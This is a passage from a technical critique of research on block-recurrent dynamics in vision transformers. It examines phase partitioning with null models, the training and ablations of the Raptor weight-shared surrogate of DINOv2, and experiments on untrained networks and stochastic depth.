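Suppose every layer adds a random vector of the same length $\sigma$, and the vectors are independent of one another. Layer 3 then differs from layer 4 exactly as layer 4 differs from layer 5, and no boundary is more real than any other. After $l$ layers the state is $x_l = u_1 + \dots + u_l$. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so $\|x_l\|^2 \approx l\sigma^2$. For $l < m$ the two states share their first $l$ steps and nothing else, so $\langle x_l, x_m\rangle \approx l\sigma^2$ as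 well. Hence

$$S_{lm} \approx \frac{l\sigma^2}{\sqrt{l}\,\sigma\,\sqrt{m}\,\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{l}{m}}.$$

Neighbouring early layers are less similar ($\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$) than neighbouring late layers ($\sqrt{5/6} \approx 0.91$), because an update of fixed length turns a short vector further than a long one. The late layers therefore look like a phase even though nothing about the updates has changed.

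Six layers can be cut into two segments in five ways. For the cut after layer 4, the six pairs among layers 1–4 have similarities 0.707, 0.577, 0.500, 0.816, 0.707 and 0.866, which sum to 4.174 before rounding. Each pair appears twice in the square and the diagonal adds 4, so the first segment scores $(4 + 2\times 4.174)/16 = 0.772$. The second scores $(2 + 2\times 0.913)/4 = 0.956$. The same calculation gives the scores for the other cuts, and the totals below use unrounded scores.

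| Cut after layer | First segment | Second segment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.816 | 1.816 |
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 1.725 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.916 | 1.717 |
| 4 | 0.772 | 0.956 | 1.728 |
| 5 | 0.754 | 1.000 | 1.754 |

With a minimum segment length of 2, the algorithm cuts after layer 4, which beats a cut after layer 2 by only 0.003. The similarities between the two segments sum to 5.26 for the cut after layer 4 and 4.67 for the cut after layer 2, so minimising this sum would have put the cut after layer 2, as would weighting each segment's score by its length.

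With a minimum length of 1, the algorithm separates layer 1 from the rest. A single layer always scores 1, because its only entry is its similarity to itself, and the sum gives that layer as much weight as the other five together. This bias can hide a real boundary. For example, if six layers form two true phases of three, with similarity 0.9 within a phase and 0.8 across phases, the correct cut scores 1.867, but isolating the first layer scores 1.872. A minimum length of 2 restores the correct cut here and ensures that every block runs at least twice.

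### The phases of DINOv2

Jacobs and colleagues applied the algorithm to DINOv2 ViT-B, using activations from 10,000 ImageNet training images. The table compares their partitions with those the same score gives for a twelve-layer random walk with equal steps and a minimum length of 2.

| $k$ | DINOv2 ViT-B | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–7, 8–12 | 1–10, 11–12 |
| 3 | 1–7, 8–10, 11–12 | 1–8, 9–10, 11–12 |
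| 4 | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 | 1–6, 7–8, 9–10, 11–12 |

The code released by Jacobs, Fel and colleagues specifies the three blocks by start and end layer, as 0–7, 7–10 and 10–12. The first number identifies the state a block receives, with 0 for the patch encoder, so layer 7 belongs only to the first phase.

With three phases, the partitions of DINOv2 and the random walk differ by a single layer, so a long first phase followed by shorter ones is weak evidence of block structure. The random walk also produces the boundary after layer 10 for every $k$, and its partitions, like DINOv2's, each keep the boundaries of the one before, so these features are weak evidence too.

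The boundary after layer 7 is more informative, because something in DINOv2 moves it closer to the middle than in the random walk. In the random walk, every phase except the first has the minimum length, whereas DINOv2 has a last phase of five layers when $k=2$ and two middle phases of three layers when $k=4$. On the random walk's matrix, cutting after layer 7 scores 1.656, compared with 1.694 for the best cut.

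That something need not be a repeated operation. If the updates are still independent but layer $i$ adds a vector of length $a_i$, with $a_0$ for the patch encoder's output, the same derivation gives

$$S^0_{lm} = \sqrt{\frac{a_0^2 + \dots + a_l^2}{a_0^2 + \dots + a_m^2}} \qquad (l < m).$$

Now let six states have squared lengths 1, 1.05, 1.10, 4.10, 4.15 and 4.20, so that the update at layer 4 is large and those at neighbouring layers are small. The similarity is at least 0.95 within layers 1–3 and within layers 4–6, and about 0.5 between the two groups. The matrix has two sharply separated blocks, even though every update points in a random direction and no two layers perform the same operation. This example supports the argument of Tomar and colleagues that small updates can produce blocks without recurrence, but a sharp edge also requires a large update, relative to the state, between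 two runs of small ones.

Their own measurements suggest that small updates cannot account for the deepest layers. In the self-supervised models they studied, the late updates are longer than the state they are added to. Adding an independent update of the same length as the state turns the state by 45 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71. A longer update turns it further. If the late layers still have a similarity above 0.71, their updates must point partly along the state. The formula for $S^0$ cannot produce this alignment, so it would be evidence of structure beyond the size of the updates.

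If the norm grows by the same factor at every layer and the updates are independent, the similarity between two layers depends only on how far apart they are. DINOv3's 63-fold growth, spread evenly over eleven steps, would give neighbouring layers a similarity of 0.69. With a value of 0.7, splitting twelve layers into 2 and 10 scores 1.266, while splitting them into 6 and 6 scores 1.126. The algorithm again splits off the shortest segment allowed, this time from either end.

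### Do the boundaries matter for a surrogate?

The boundaries are useful, whatever produced them, if a shared block can imitate the layers between them better than it can imitate other groups of layers. Jacobs and colleagues tested this on a smaller task, CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B to 90.7% accuracy and ran max-cut on its activations for two, three and four phases. For comparison, they drew ten random contiguous partitions and ten random non-contiguous ones, in which layers that share a block need not be adjacent. They excluded the max-cut solution from both sets. They then trained a weight-shared surrogate on each partition for 100 epochs and scored it with the fine-tuned network's classifier.

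Surrogates with only two blocks came close to the original network. The max-cut partitions often scored more than one standard deviation above the random ones. This advantage is modest, because if the random partitions' accuracies were normally distributed, about one in six would beat a partition exactly one standard deviation above their mean. The number of standard deviations also doesn't give the difference in percentage points, which could be small if most partitions work well.

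The contiguous partitions are the fairer baselines. In a non-contiguous partition, one block has to imitate layers from distant parts of the network, where the states differ a good deal in almost any residual network. Outperforming such a partition shows that neighbouring layers belong together, which would also be true of an equal-step random walk, but it gives little evidence about where one phase ends.

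For two phases, the max-cut split could be compared with all ten alternatives, since a twelve-layer network has only eleven contiguous two-way splits. Training a surrogate on each would show where the max-cut split ranks, and it would have a one-in-eleven chance of coming first at random. There are 55 partitions into three phases and 165 into four, and ten random draws will include very uneven ones that perform poorly for reasons unrelated to phases. A closer test would keep the lengths 7, 3 and 2 and change their order, or move one boundary by a single layer.

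### Fixing a threshold instead of the number of phases

Tomar and colleagues want to replace each phase with a single layer, so they ask how few phases will do. They use the average cosine distance $d_{ab}$ between layers $a$ and $b$, and require that the first layer $s_j$ and last layer $e_j$ of every phase differ by at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. Among the partitions that satisfy this, they take the one with the fewest phases, and break ties by making the worst phase as good as possible:

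$$\min_{\text{partitions}} \Big( k,\; \max_j d_{s_j e_j} \Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_{s_j e_j} \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } j.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more phases. Putting a layer in its own phase helps here only by meeting the constraint, so the method doesn't favor single-layer phases unless the threshold requires them.

This method has its own bias, however. For the six-layer random walk with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it allows a phase only if $\sqrt{s_j/e_j} \ge 0.8$, so the number of the phase's first layer must be at least 64% of the number of its last. The resulting phases are 1, 2–3 and 4–6. They become longer with depth, whereas max-cut gave the twelve-layer walk one long phase followed by short ones. Because the two methods produce opposite patterns on a network without phases, a boundary on which they agree in a real network is more credible than one that only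 one of them finds.

Tomar and colleagues' six-phase partition of H0-mini, a twelve-layer model for microscope images of tissue, looks different from the random walk's. The phases end at layers 2, 5, 7, 9, 10 and 11 (counting from zero), which gives lengths of 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The phases become shorter with depth, so direction changes faster in the late layers than equal independent steps would allow.

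The constraint compares only the first and last layers of a phase. If a token's direction turns by 60 degrees and then turns back, the first and third states have a distance of 0 and the method accepts all three layers as one phase, although the middle state has a cosine of only 0.5 with the other two. Tomar and colleagues define redundancy by the largest distance between any two layers in a group, which would detect this case. The two criteria agree when similarity falls steadily as layers get farther apart, and replacing $d_{s_j e_j}$ with the largest distance inside the phase takes little extra computation. Tomar and colleagues describe their partitioning as an approximation and report that better phase discovery improves the compressed models.

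### Choosing the number of phases and a null model

The max-cut score cannot be used to choose $k$, because it rises with $k$ even when there are no phases. For the twelve-layer random walk, the best average score per phase is 0.847 with two phases, 0.893 with three and 0.916 with four, and it reaches 1 when every layer is its own phase. An elbow in this curve can be interpreted only by comparison with the curve for a null model. Using a threshold does not settle the number of phases, because the threshold must also be chosen. For twelve-layer models of natural images, Tomar and colleagues compare versions with five and six phases, while Jacobs and colleagues use two to four.

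A surrogate's accuracy is a better guide to the number of blocks. For DINOv2, accuracy improves clearly from two blocks to three but hardly at all from three to four, which favours three.

The formula for $S^0$ is a good default null model. It needs only the lengths of the patch encoder's output and of each layer's update, which the analyst can record for each token while computing $S$. Running the same algorithm on $S^0$, with the same $k$ and minimum length, gives the partition that independent updates of those sizes would produce. The equal-step version is easier to calculate but is a less demanding test, because real layers differ in how much they add. Where $S$ exceeds $S^0$ within a phase, the updates reinforce one another in direction, and step size does not explain the excess. A third option is an untrained copy of the network, which instead tests whether training produced the pattern.

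If the real and null partitions coincide, the boundaries carry no information beyond the sizes of the updates. If they differ, surrogates are worth training on both. For DINOv2 with three blocks and the equal-step null, the comparison is between the schedules 7, 3, 2 and 8, 2, 2. The two have the same number of parameters and running time, so a clear difference in their errors on held-out images would have to come from where the boundaries lie.

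## Training a weight-shared copy of a pretrained network

Once the analyst has chosen the number of blocks, max-cut determines how often each one runs, but training has to find the weights. Jacobs and colleagues train their surrogate, Raptor, in two stages. First they train each block separately on its phase, starting from the teacher's states. Then they chain the blocks together and train the whole copy with its own outputs as inputs to later steps.

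### Recording the teacher's states

The teacher is DINOv2 ViT-B with four registers, and the training images come from ImageNet-1k. The teacher's weights never change, so it has to process each image only once. The code released by Jacobs and colleagues runs the teacher in advance and stores its states on disk, which takes about five hours on one H100 GPU.

Disk space is the bigger constraint. Each image has 13 states, counting the patch encoder's output, and each state has 261 vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 5.2 megabytes per image, or about 6.7 terabytes for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. An analyst without that much space can run the teacher alongside the surrogate, which adds a forward pass for every image in every epoch. Running the teacher also allows a new random crop each time, whereas stored states limit training to the saved crops.

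Each phase then gets one block with the architecture of a DINOv2 layer. With three phases, the blocks run seven, three and two times. The copy reuses DINOv2's patch encoder and final layer normalisation, both frozen. Its three blocks have about 21 million parameters, compared with 85 million in DINOv2's twelve layers. Computation stays the same because the blocks still run twelve times in total per image.

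### Two losses for one block

One way to train a block $B$ that covers layers $s+1$ to $e$ is teacher forcing. At every layer, the block receives the teacher's state and predicts the next one.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TF}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{\ell=s+1}^{e} \big\| B(f_{\ell-1}(x)) - f_\ell(x) \big\|^2$$

The other way is autoregressive. The block receives the true state only once, at the start of the phase, and afterwards works from its own predictions:

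$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AR}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{\ell=s+1}^{e} \big\| \hat f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x) \big\|^2, \qquad \hat f_s = f_s, \quad \hat f_\ell = B(\hat f_{\ell-1}).$$

The two losses are equal at the first layer of a phase and can differ at every later layer. Teacher forcing is easier to parallelize because all the inputs are known beforehand, so the block can process every layer of its phase at once. The autoregressive loss requires running the steps in order and backpropagating through all of them, but it matches how the copy will run after training.

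Jacobs and colleagues combine the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TF}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AR}} + \Omega(\theta).$$

The last term regularises the block's weights $\theta$. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 over the first 5 of 20 epochs, so for the last 15 the block trains only on its own predictions. Training uses AdamW with a batch size of 64. The learning rate rises to $10^{-4}$ over the first 10,000 steps and then falls gradually to $10^{-6}$. No block needs another block's output at this stage, so each can train on a separate machine.

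### How one-step errors compound

Teacher forcing on its own gives a copy that is almost useless, and a small example shows why. Let a state consist of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and let the teacher's states in a seven-layer phase be $(0,0), (1,0), \dots, (7,0)$. Suppose training has produced a block of the form

$$(p,\,q) \to (p+1,\; cq + 0.05).$$

The block gets $p$ right and makes a small error in $q$. On the teacher's states $q$ is always 0, so the error of a single step is 0.05 whatever the value of $c$. The teacher-forcing loss is therefore $7 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0175$ for every $c$. Its gradient with respect to $c$ is zero, so teacher forcing does not favour any value of $c$.

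When the block runs on its own outputs, each step's error in $q$ is passed to the next step, and $c$ matters a great deal.

| Step | Error with $c=0.5$ | Error with $c=1$ | Error with $c=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.25 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 0.098 | 0.30 | 3.15 |
| 7 | 0.099 | 0.35 | 6.35 |
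| Autoregressive loss | 0.053 | 0.35 | 53.4 |

With $c=0.5$ the error levels off just below 0.1. With $c=2$ it roughly doubles at each step and ends up nearly as large as the distance the teacher moved. The autoregressive loss is about a thousand times larger for the block with $c=2$, so its gradient pushes $c$ away from 2.

A real block trains on states from over a million images. These states vary in many directions, so teacher forcing teaches the block something about how to treat a displaced state. But the copy's errors can point in directions in which the teacher's states hardly vary, and there teacher forcing constrains the block's behaviour no more than it constrains $c$ in the example.

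Autoregressive training rewards a block for shrinking its own errors, whether or not the teacher's layers would shrink the same displacement. In the example, training would favour a smaller $c$ in the copy even if the teacher's layers doubled a small displacement in $q$. Contraction in a surrogate may therefore result from the training method. To attribute it to the original network, one has to perturb the original network's states and check whether they recover too.

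### Joining the blocks

During the first stage, the second block always starts from the teacher's state 7. In the assembled copy, it starts from the first block's approximation of that state, so the mismatch that autoregressive training removed within each phase remains at the boundaries between phases. The second stage removes it by chaining the blocks and training them end to end with $\lambda = 0$. The copy receives no true state except the patch encoder's output, and the loss covers all twelve layers. Training runs for another 20 epochs with the same optimiser settings.

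The loss also weights the token types separately:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{cls}}\|\hat X_{\mathrm{cls}} - X_{\mathrm{cls}}\|_F^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{reg}}\|\hat X_{\mathrm{reg}} - X_{\mathrm{reg}}\|_F^2 + \lambda_{\mathrm{patch}}\|\hat X_{\mathrm{patch}} - X_{\mathrm{patch}}\|_F^2.$$

In the first stage, only the last block uses these weights, which are 0.34 for CLS, 0.33 for registers and 0.33 for patches. In the second stage they are 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. If the squared norms are sums over tokens, as in the formula, the first set has almost no effect, because three nearly equal weights leave the 256 patch tokens as dominant as before. The weights make more sense if the code averages within each token type, which would fit Jacobs and colleagues' description of the loss as a mean squared error. In that case, the CLS token's share of the loss rises from 1 part in 261, about 0.4%, to 34% in the first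 stage and 45% in the second.

The loss does not correct for the growth of the states with depth, so a 10% error on a state with ten times the norm counts a hundred times as much. The second stage therefore mainly trains the copy to match the late layers. A copy can end with a good final state and comparatively poor early ones, which is another reason to report the error at every layer.

Anyone repeating the work has to choose between slightly different recipes. The example commands from Jacobs and colleagues set the learning rate to $3\times10^{-4}$, three times the published peak, and use SwiGLU, a feed-forward design in which one linear map controls how much of another's output passes through. Their October 2025 draft also uses SwiGLU, "for improved accuracy", while the later version describes blocks that mirror DINOv2's. SwiGLU needs three weight matrices, and the ordinary design needs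 two. At the same hidden width, the third matrix adds about 2.4 million parameters to a block of 7.1 million, and proportionally more computation per token. The block-recurrent hypothesis requires equal computation, so the hidden width has to shrink by a third. Both versions also give the feature width as 784, which must be a misprint for 768, because the copy has to produce states of the teacher's size.

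### Depth scaling

As described so far, each block is autonomous within its phase. Raptor then adds what Jacobs and colleagues call depth scaling, which tells the block which layer it is imitating. A small network takes the layer index $\ell$ as a single number, expands it to 16 hidden units and maps those to three vectors of 768 numbers:

$$\big(s_\ell^{\mathrm{att}},\, s_\ell^{\mathrm{mlp}},\, s_\ell^{\mathrm{out}}\big) = W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 \ell + b_1) + b_2.$$

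SiLU is the smooth nonlinearity $z/(1+e^{-z})$. The three vectors rescale attention, the feed-forward network and the block's output, one feature at a time. They are the same for every token and every image.

This small network has 39,200 parameters per block, or about 118,000 for three blocks, but it provides less freedom than that count suggests. The index takes only twelve values, so after training a table of $12 \times 3 \times 768 = 27{,}648$ scales could replace the network. That is about 0.04% of the 64 million parameters that sharing removes. The network hardly restricts the scales, though. A block runs at most seven times, and sixteen hidden units are generally enough to fit seven arbitrary sets of values, so neighbouring steps need not have similar scales.

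Scaling can do more than adjust a token's length. An attention scale near zero would make a step purely feed-forward, and an output scale near zero on some features would erase them. Scaling cannot mix features in new ways, because every step still uses the same attention and feed-forward matrices. Reading off the twelve sets of scales would show how much of this range Raptor uses. If each set is roughly constant across features, depth scaling mainly corrects the size of the updates. If individual features switch on and off between steps of one phase, the block performs different operations with the same weights.

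### What each part of the recipe contributes

Jacobs and colleagues add the parts one at a time to a three-block copy and measure ImageNet accuracy. All rows of the table but the last use DINOv2's own classifier without retraining. The table also includes the corresponding figures from the October 2025 draft.

| Added step | Later version (%) | Gain (points) | October 2025 draft (%) | Gain (points) |
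|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing only | 3.9 | – | 1.2 | – |
| Autoregressive loss, with $\lambda$ falling to 0 | 72.7 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 60.9 |
| Depth scaling | 75.2 | 2.5 | 63.3 | 1.2 |
| Extra weight on CLS in the last block | 76.7 | 1.5 | 67.9 | 4.6 |
| Joint training of all blocks | 82.4 | 5.7 | 81.2 | 13.3 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 83.0 | 0.6 | 82.1 | 0.9 |

The collapse under teacher forcing agrees with the example above. The copies' 1.2% accuracy is still above the 0.1% expected by chance on 1,000 classes, so they retain some information about the correct class, although Jacobs and colleagues describe the result in the draft as worse than random. The ablation shows that teacher forcing alone is not enough, but it doesn't show whether teacher forcing helps, because no run uses the autoregressive loss alone from the first step.

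Joint training adds 5.7 points, but it also doubles the number of epochs and changes the token weights, and either change could account for part of the gain. A fair control would train the separate blocks for another 20 epochs with the new token weights and chain them only afterwards.

The 82.4% before fine-tuning is in some ways more impressive than the final 83.0%, because a classifier trained on the teacher's features works almost as well on the copy's. The copy's last state must therefore be close to the teacher's in the directions the classifier uses. A retrained probe would give weaker evidence, since it could undo a rotation or any other invertible linear distortion of the features.

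The most important missing number for the block-recurrent hypothesis is the final score of a strictly autonomous copy, one without depth scaling. The copy in the second row, which scores 72.7%, is autonomous within each phase but lacks the CLS weighting and joint training. Every later row includes depth scaling. The October 2025 draft adds the steps in the same order, so it doesn't give this score either.

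The 2.5 points that depth scaling adds in the first stage may not carry over to the end. The later version's copy is 8.8 points ahead of the draft's before joint training, but only 1.2 ahead afterwards. Joint training evidently makes up for much of a weaker start, so an autonomous copy would probably finish less than 2.5 points below 83.0%. This is a guess from two recipes that may differ in several ways. A simple test would be to run both stages with the commands from Jacobs and colleagues but leave out the `t_scale` option, which is apparently the switch for depth scaling.

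### Results against DINOv2

For the main comparison, Jacobs and colleagues freeze each copy and train a linear probe on it for each of the three benchmarks. The scores are means over three training runs, and the percentages are relative to ViT-B's scores.

| Network | ImageNet-1k accuracy (%) | ADE20k mIoU (%) | NYUv2 error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, $k=2$ | 81.2 (96% of ViT-B) | 39.6 (83%) | 0.648 (12% higher) |
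| Raptor, $k=3$ | 83.0 (98%) | 43.0 (91%) | 0.618 (7% higher) |
| Raptor, $k=4$ | 83.2 (98%) | 43.6 (92%) | 0.607 (5% higher) |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 80.9 (96%) | 44.6 (94%) | 0.600 (4% higher) |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

The headline result is that two blocks recover 96% of the teacher's classification accuracy, but they recover only 83% of its segmentation score. Even with four blocks, Raptor performs worse than ViT-S on both segmentation and depth estimation.

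Reporting scores as percentages of the teacher's score also makes the classification result look stronger than it is, because ViT-S also reaches 96%. A stricter scale sets ViT-S at 0 and ViT-B at 100. On this scale, the two-block copy scores 8 on ImageNet, the three-block copy 58 and the four-block copy 64. All three copies have negative scores on ADE20k and NYUv2, with the four-block copy at about −34 on ADE20k and −32 on NYUv2.

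The three-block copy is naturally compared with ViT-S because both have about 21 million parameters. Halving the feature width cuts a layer's parameters to a quarter, so twelve ViT-S layers have as many as three ViT-B blocks. The copy is 2.1 points better than ViT-S on ImageNet, but 1.6 points worse on ADE20k and 0.018 metres worse on NYUv2, and it needs roughly four times the computation. This makes it a poor way to compress the network, but Jacobs and colleagues say that compression is not their aim. Their hypothesis concerns only whether a few shared blocks can do what the pretrained network does.

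The probes' inputs may partly explain why performance drops so much more on segmentation than on classification. The ImageNet probe takes the CLS token and the average of all the patch tokens, while the ADE20k probe classifies each patch from its own token. If the copy makes unrelated errors on 256 patches, averaging reduces them sixteenfold, but the segmentation probe doesn't average. The training loss also heavily favours the CLS token, if the token weights work as suggested above.

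The training and test images also differ. Raptor learns from ImageNet photographs, most of which show one main object, while ADE20k and NYUv2 contain whole scenes. The NYUv2 images are also larger. Padded to a multiple of the patch size, they measure 490 by 644 pixels and produce 1,610 patches, about six times as many as a 224 by 224 image. A block that imitates its teacher well at one resolution may do so less well at another. These explanations are compatible with the hypothesis, but another possibility, that patch tokens need a different operation at each layer, would count against it. Measuring the copy's state error on ADE20k and ImageNet images at the same resolution would help separate these explanations. A much larger error on ADE20k would suggest that the training images are responsible, while a similar error on both would suggest another cause.

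The fourth block adds only 0.2 points to classification, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. It helps the dense tasks somewhat more. The depth error on NYUv2 falls by 0.030 metres from two blocks to three and by another 0.011 metres from three to four, so the case for stopping at three blocks is weaker for depth estimation than for classification.

Published summaries of this work differ on how close the two-block copy comes to DINOv2 ViT-B. In the October 2025 draft, Jacobs and colleagues report 79.9% for the copy and 84.6% for DINOv2 ViT-B, a ratio of 94%. The abstract on the conference website, *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues), also gives 94%. The later version gives 96%, as does the conference poster, *Discovering Implicit Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (Jacobs, Hakim and colleagues, 2026), which also gives 98%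 for three blocks. The draft's two-block copy was 1.2 points below ViT-S, so the small lead over ViT-S appeared only with the later models.

Both versions have the same number of blocks and the same boundaries between phases, yet the three-block copy improved from 40.6 to 43.0 on ADE20k. That gain of 2.4 points is larger than the 0.6 gained by adding a fourth block to the later copy, so details of training can evidently matter more than an extra block. Every score in the table is therefore a lower limit on what that number of shared blocks can achieve, and the remaining gap to ViT-B could be due to poor training as easily as to a flaw in the hypothesis.

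### How closely the copy follows the teacher's states

The hypothesis is about intermediate states, so benchmark scores are only indirect evidence for it. On ImageNet validation images, the cosine similarity is mostly above 0.7 for copies with two, three and four blocks, and it is high at the last layer.

The other measure is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the teacher's states that the copy accounts for. In the October 2025 draft, Jacobs and colleagues give values of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.73 for two, three and four blocks. The later version shows new values only in a plot. If the draft uses the ordinary definition of $R^2$, the two-block copy leaves 41% of the variance unexplained, and its typical error is 64% of the states' standard deviation, compared with 54% for three blocks.

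These errors are large for a copy that keeps 94% or 97% of the teacher's accuracy, as the draft's two- and three-block models do. Accuracy can stay high because a linear classifier's prediction depends only on the differences between its 1,000 class scores, and errors that barely change those differences have little effect on accuracy. The low $R^2$ does mean that accuracy overstates how well the copy reproduces the teacher's computation, so a copy with 98% of the accuracy may reproduce less than 98% of the patch tokens' movement.

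The $R^2$ values for small networks are not comparable with these, because Jacobs and colleagues compute them after rescaling and shifting each of the copy's token vectors to fit the teacher's as well as possible. A copy whose token vectors were correct except for being half the right length would still score 1. They chose this version to keep the measure stable over many runs, some of which fitted badly, but it does not detect the length errors that a shared block is likely to make when norms grow with depth.

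The cosine similarity and $R^2$ results don't include a baseline score for a block that returns its input unchanged. The ratio $r_\ell$, the copy's error relative to the teacher's movement, would supply that baseline. Computing it requires no further training, only one pass of the teacher and the finished copy over the validation images. Computing it separately for each token type would also show whether the copy differs most from the teacher on the patch tokens, which the dense tasks depend on.

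## Testing whether training creates the structure

A few shared blocks can reproduce much of what DINOv2 computes, but they might do the same for any network with this architecture, trained or not. To investigate this, Jacobs and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100, where they could vary the training conditions. They also swapped layers within DINOv2. Their comparison with random partitions addresses the separate question of where the block boundaries lie.

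### What the reconstruction score counts

The CIFAR-100 experiments use the version of $R^2$ that first rescales and shifts each of the copy's token vectors. This version equals the squared correlation between the entries of the copy's vector and those of the teacher's.

The variance here is calculated across the entries of a single vector, so features shared by all images count as much as features that distinguish them. If a fixed vector accounts for 80% of the variance in every CLS token and the rest is unrelated to it, a copy that outputs this vector for every image scores 0.8.

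Returning the input unchanged can also give a high $R^2$. When a vector's entries average close to zero, the $R^2$ of this copy is the square of the cosine similarity between input and target, which is 0.64 for a cosine of 0.8 and 0.90 for a cosine of 0.95. So anything that makes the states within a phase more similar makes a high $R^2$ easier to reach, even if no operation repeats.

The instructions that Jacobs, Fel and colleagues published with their code cover the DINOv2 results but not these smaller experiments. Anyone repeating the experiments has to choose some of the settings. They can also add a baseline that copies its input, without any extra training.

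### Untrained networks

Jacobs and colleagues trained a separate three-block surrogate on each of four teachers. The first was a trained vision transformer, and the other three had random weights. Of those three, one was otherwise unchanged, one had no skip (residual) connections, and one kept only its skip connections, so every layer returned its input unchanged. The skip-only network is a useful check on the method because a block that adds nothing to its input reproduces it perfectly.

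Raptor reconstructed the untrained network with a higher $R^2$ than the trained one, and removing the skip connections from the untrained network lowered its $R^2$ only slightly. A high $R^2$ is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to repeat an operation.

Jacobs and colleagues report the opposite result in the October 2025 draft, where training increases the similarity between layers and improves the reconstruction of the last CLS token. They trained that teacher with a 30% chance of skipping each layer, which by itself makes a network easier to copy, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of layer skipping. They still conclude that a network need not be trained to be compressible in this way.

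How can one block reproduce twelve random layers? Suppose layer $\ell$ adds a fixed vector $u_\ell$, and the twelve vectors are perpendicular, as random vectors in 768 dimensions nearly are. No two layers do the same thing. Let $a_\ell$ be the amount of $u_\ell$ in the current state, which is 0 until layer $\ell$ runs and 1 afterwards. A single shared block can follow the whole sequence with the rule

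$$a_1 \leftarrow 1, \qquad a_\ell \leftarrow a_{\ell-1} \quad (\ell = 2, \dots, 12),$$

which sets all the amounts at once and leaves the rest of the state alone. With three layers, the amounts go from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The block needs no step number, because the vectors already in the state determine which one comes next. Applying it again changes nothing, so the copy even has a fixed point, although the original layers were not approaching one.

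Real untrained layers also respond to the image, so this is only part of the explanation. But the CLS token starts from the same vector for every image and passes through the same random layers, so much of its movement may be common to all images. The surrogate's task may be even easier without skip connections. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas showed in 2021 that stacked attention layers without skip connections or feed-forward networks quickly make all the tokens in a sequence alike. Feed-forward networks slow this down. If the states of different images also become alike, the surrogate mostly has to reproduce the same twelve vectors in order for every image.

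Jacobs and colleagues conclude that block structure reflects both "an intrinsic property of the residual ViT architecture" and a recurrence that emerges through training. The results from untrained networks support a version of the first claim, though the small effect of removing skip connections suggests that the residual part of the architecture matters less than the wording implies. These results do not support the second claim, which needs evidence from other experiments. In the draft, Jacobs and colleagues list as a contribution that block structure "emerges during training". In the later version, they change this item to say that the structure is associated with compressibility, although they still write in the abstract that training helps promote it.

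None of this refutes the block-recurrent hypothesis, which claims only that suitable blocks exist for a trained network. The DINOv2 copies also keep most of the teacher's ImageNet accuracy, which is stronger evidence than $R^2$ because a copy that ignored differences between images could not do so. A fairer comparison between trained and untrained teachers would subtract each layer's mean state over images and then compute $r_\ell$, the copy's error relative to the teacher's movement within a phase.

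### Stochastic depth

Stochastic depth, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2016, skips layers at random during training:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + b_\ell F_\ell(x_\ell),$$

where $b_\ell$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise (implementations also rescale the updates to keep their average size the same). After training, every layer runs. Jacobs and colleagues trained ViT-B/14 networks from scratch on CIFAR-100 with the same $p$ at every layer, for values from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They then fitted a three-block Raptor to each network. The figures below follow from the definition for a twelve-layer network.

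| Skip rate $p$ | Average number of layers that run | Chance that no layer runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | below 0.001% |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 1.4% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 28% |

If no layer runs, the CLS token receives no information about the image, and the classifier gives every image the same answer. At a skip rate of 0.9, this happens in more than a quarter of training passes. Jacobs and colleagues found that training was abnormal at skip rates of 0.7 and above, and the later version leaves those networks out of the analysis.

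Across the remaining seven rates, similarity between layers, reconstruction by Raptor and classification accuracy in both teachers and surrogates all rise with the skip rate. In the draft, which analyses all ten networks, the teacher's accuracy peaks at an intermediate rate while reconstruction keeps improving. The excluded networks are probably poor models of vision, but they are informative here because, like the untrained networks, they are easy to reconstruct without being good at the task.

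The likely mechanism is that each layer must work whether or not the previous layer ran. Without skipping, layer 6 always receives a state that five layers have updated, and layer 7 one that six have updated. With $p = 0.5$, the number of earlier updates varies from 0 to 5 for layer 6 and from 0 to 6 for layer 7, and the two probability distributions overlap by 84%. Both layers must therefore handle nearly the same range of inputs, and each must produce a state that any later layer can use. This should push the states towards a common format, and it also favours overlap in what neighbouring layers do.

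Training with skipped layers could also make each layer's update small, so that skipping one matters less. States would then be more similar and easier to reconstruct even if the layers shared no operation. Jacobs and colleagues report a positive association between similarity and reconstruction, but this does not distinguish between the explanations, because a surrogate that returned its input unchanged would produce the same association. Because they set the skip rate themselves, their experiment is good evidence that skipping makes networks easier to reconstruct, but it does not show how much of the gain comes from repeated computation.

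It would help to swap neighbouring layers in these networks and compare the damage with that from deleting the same layer. Skipping layers during training makes a network tolerate deletion, so a rise in tolerance to both would be uninformative. If swaps became harmless faster than deletions, that would suggest the layers perform the same function.

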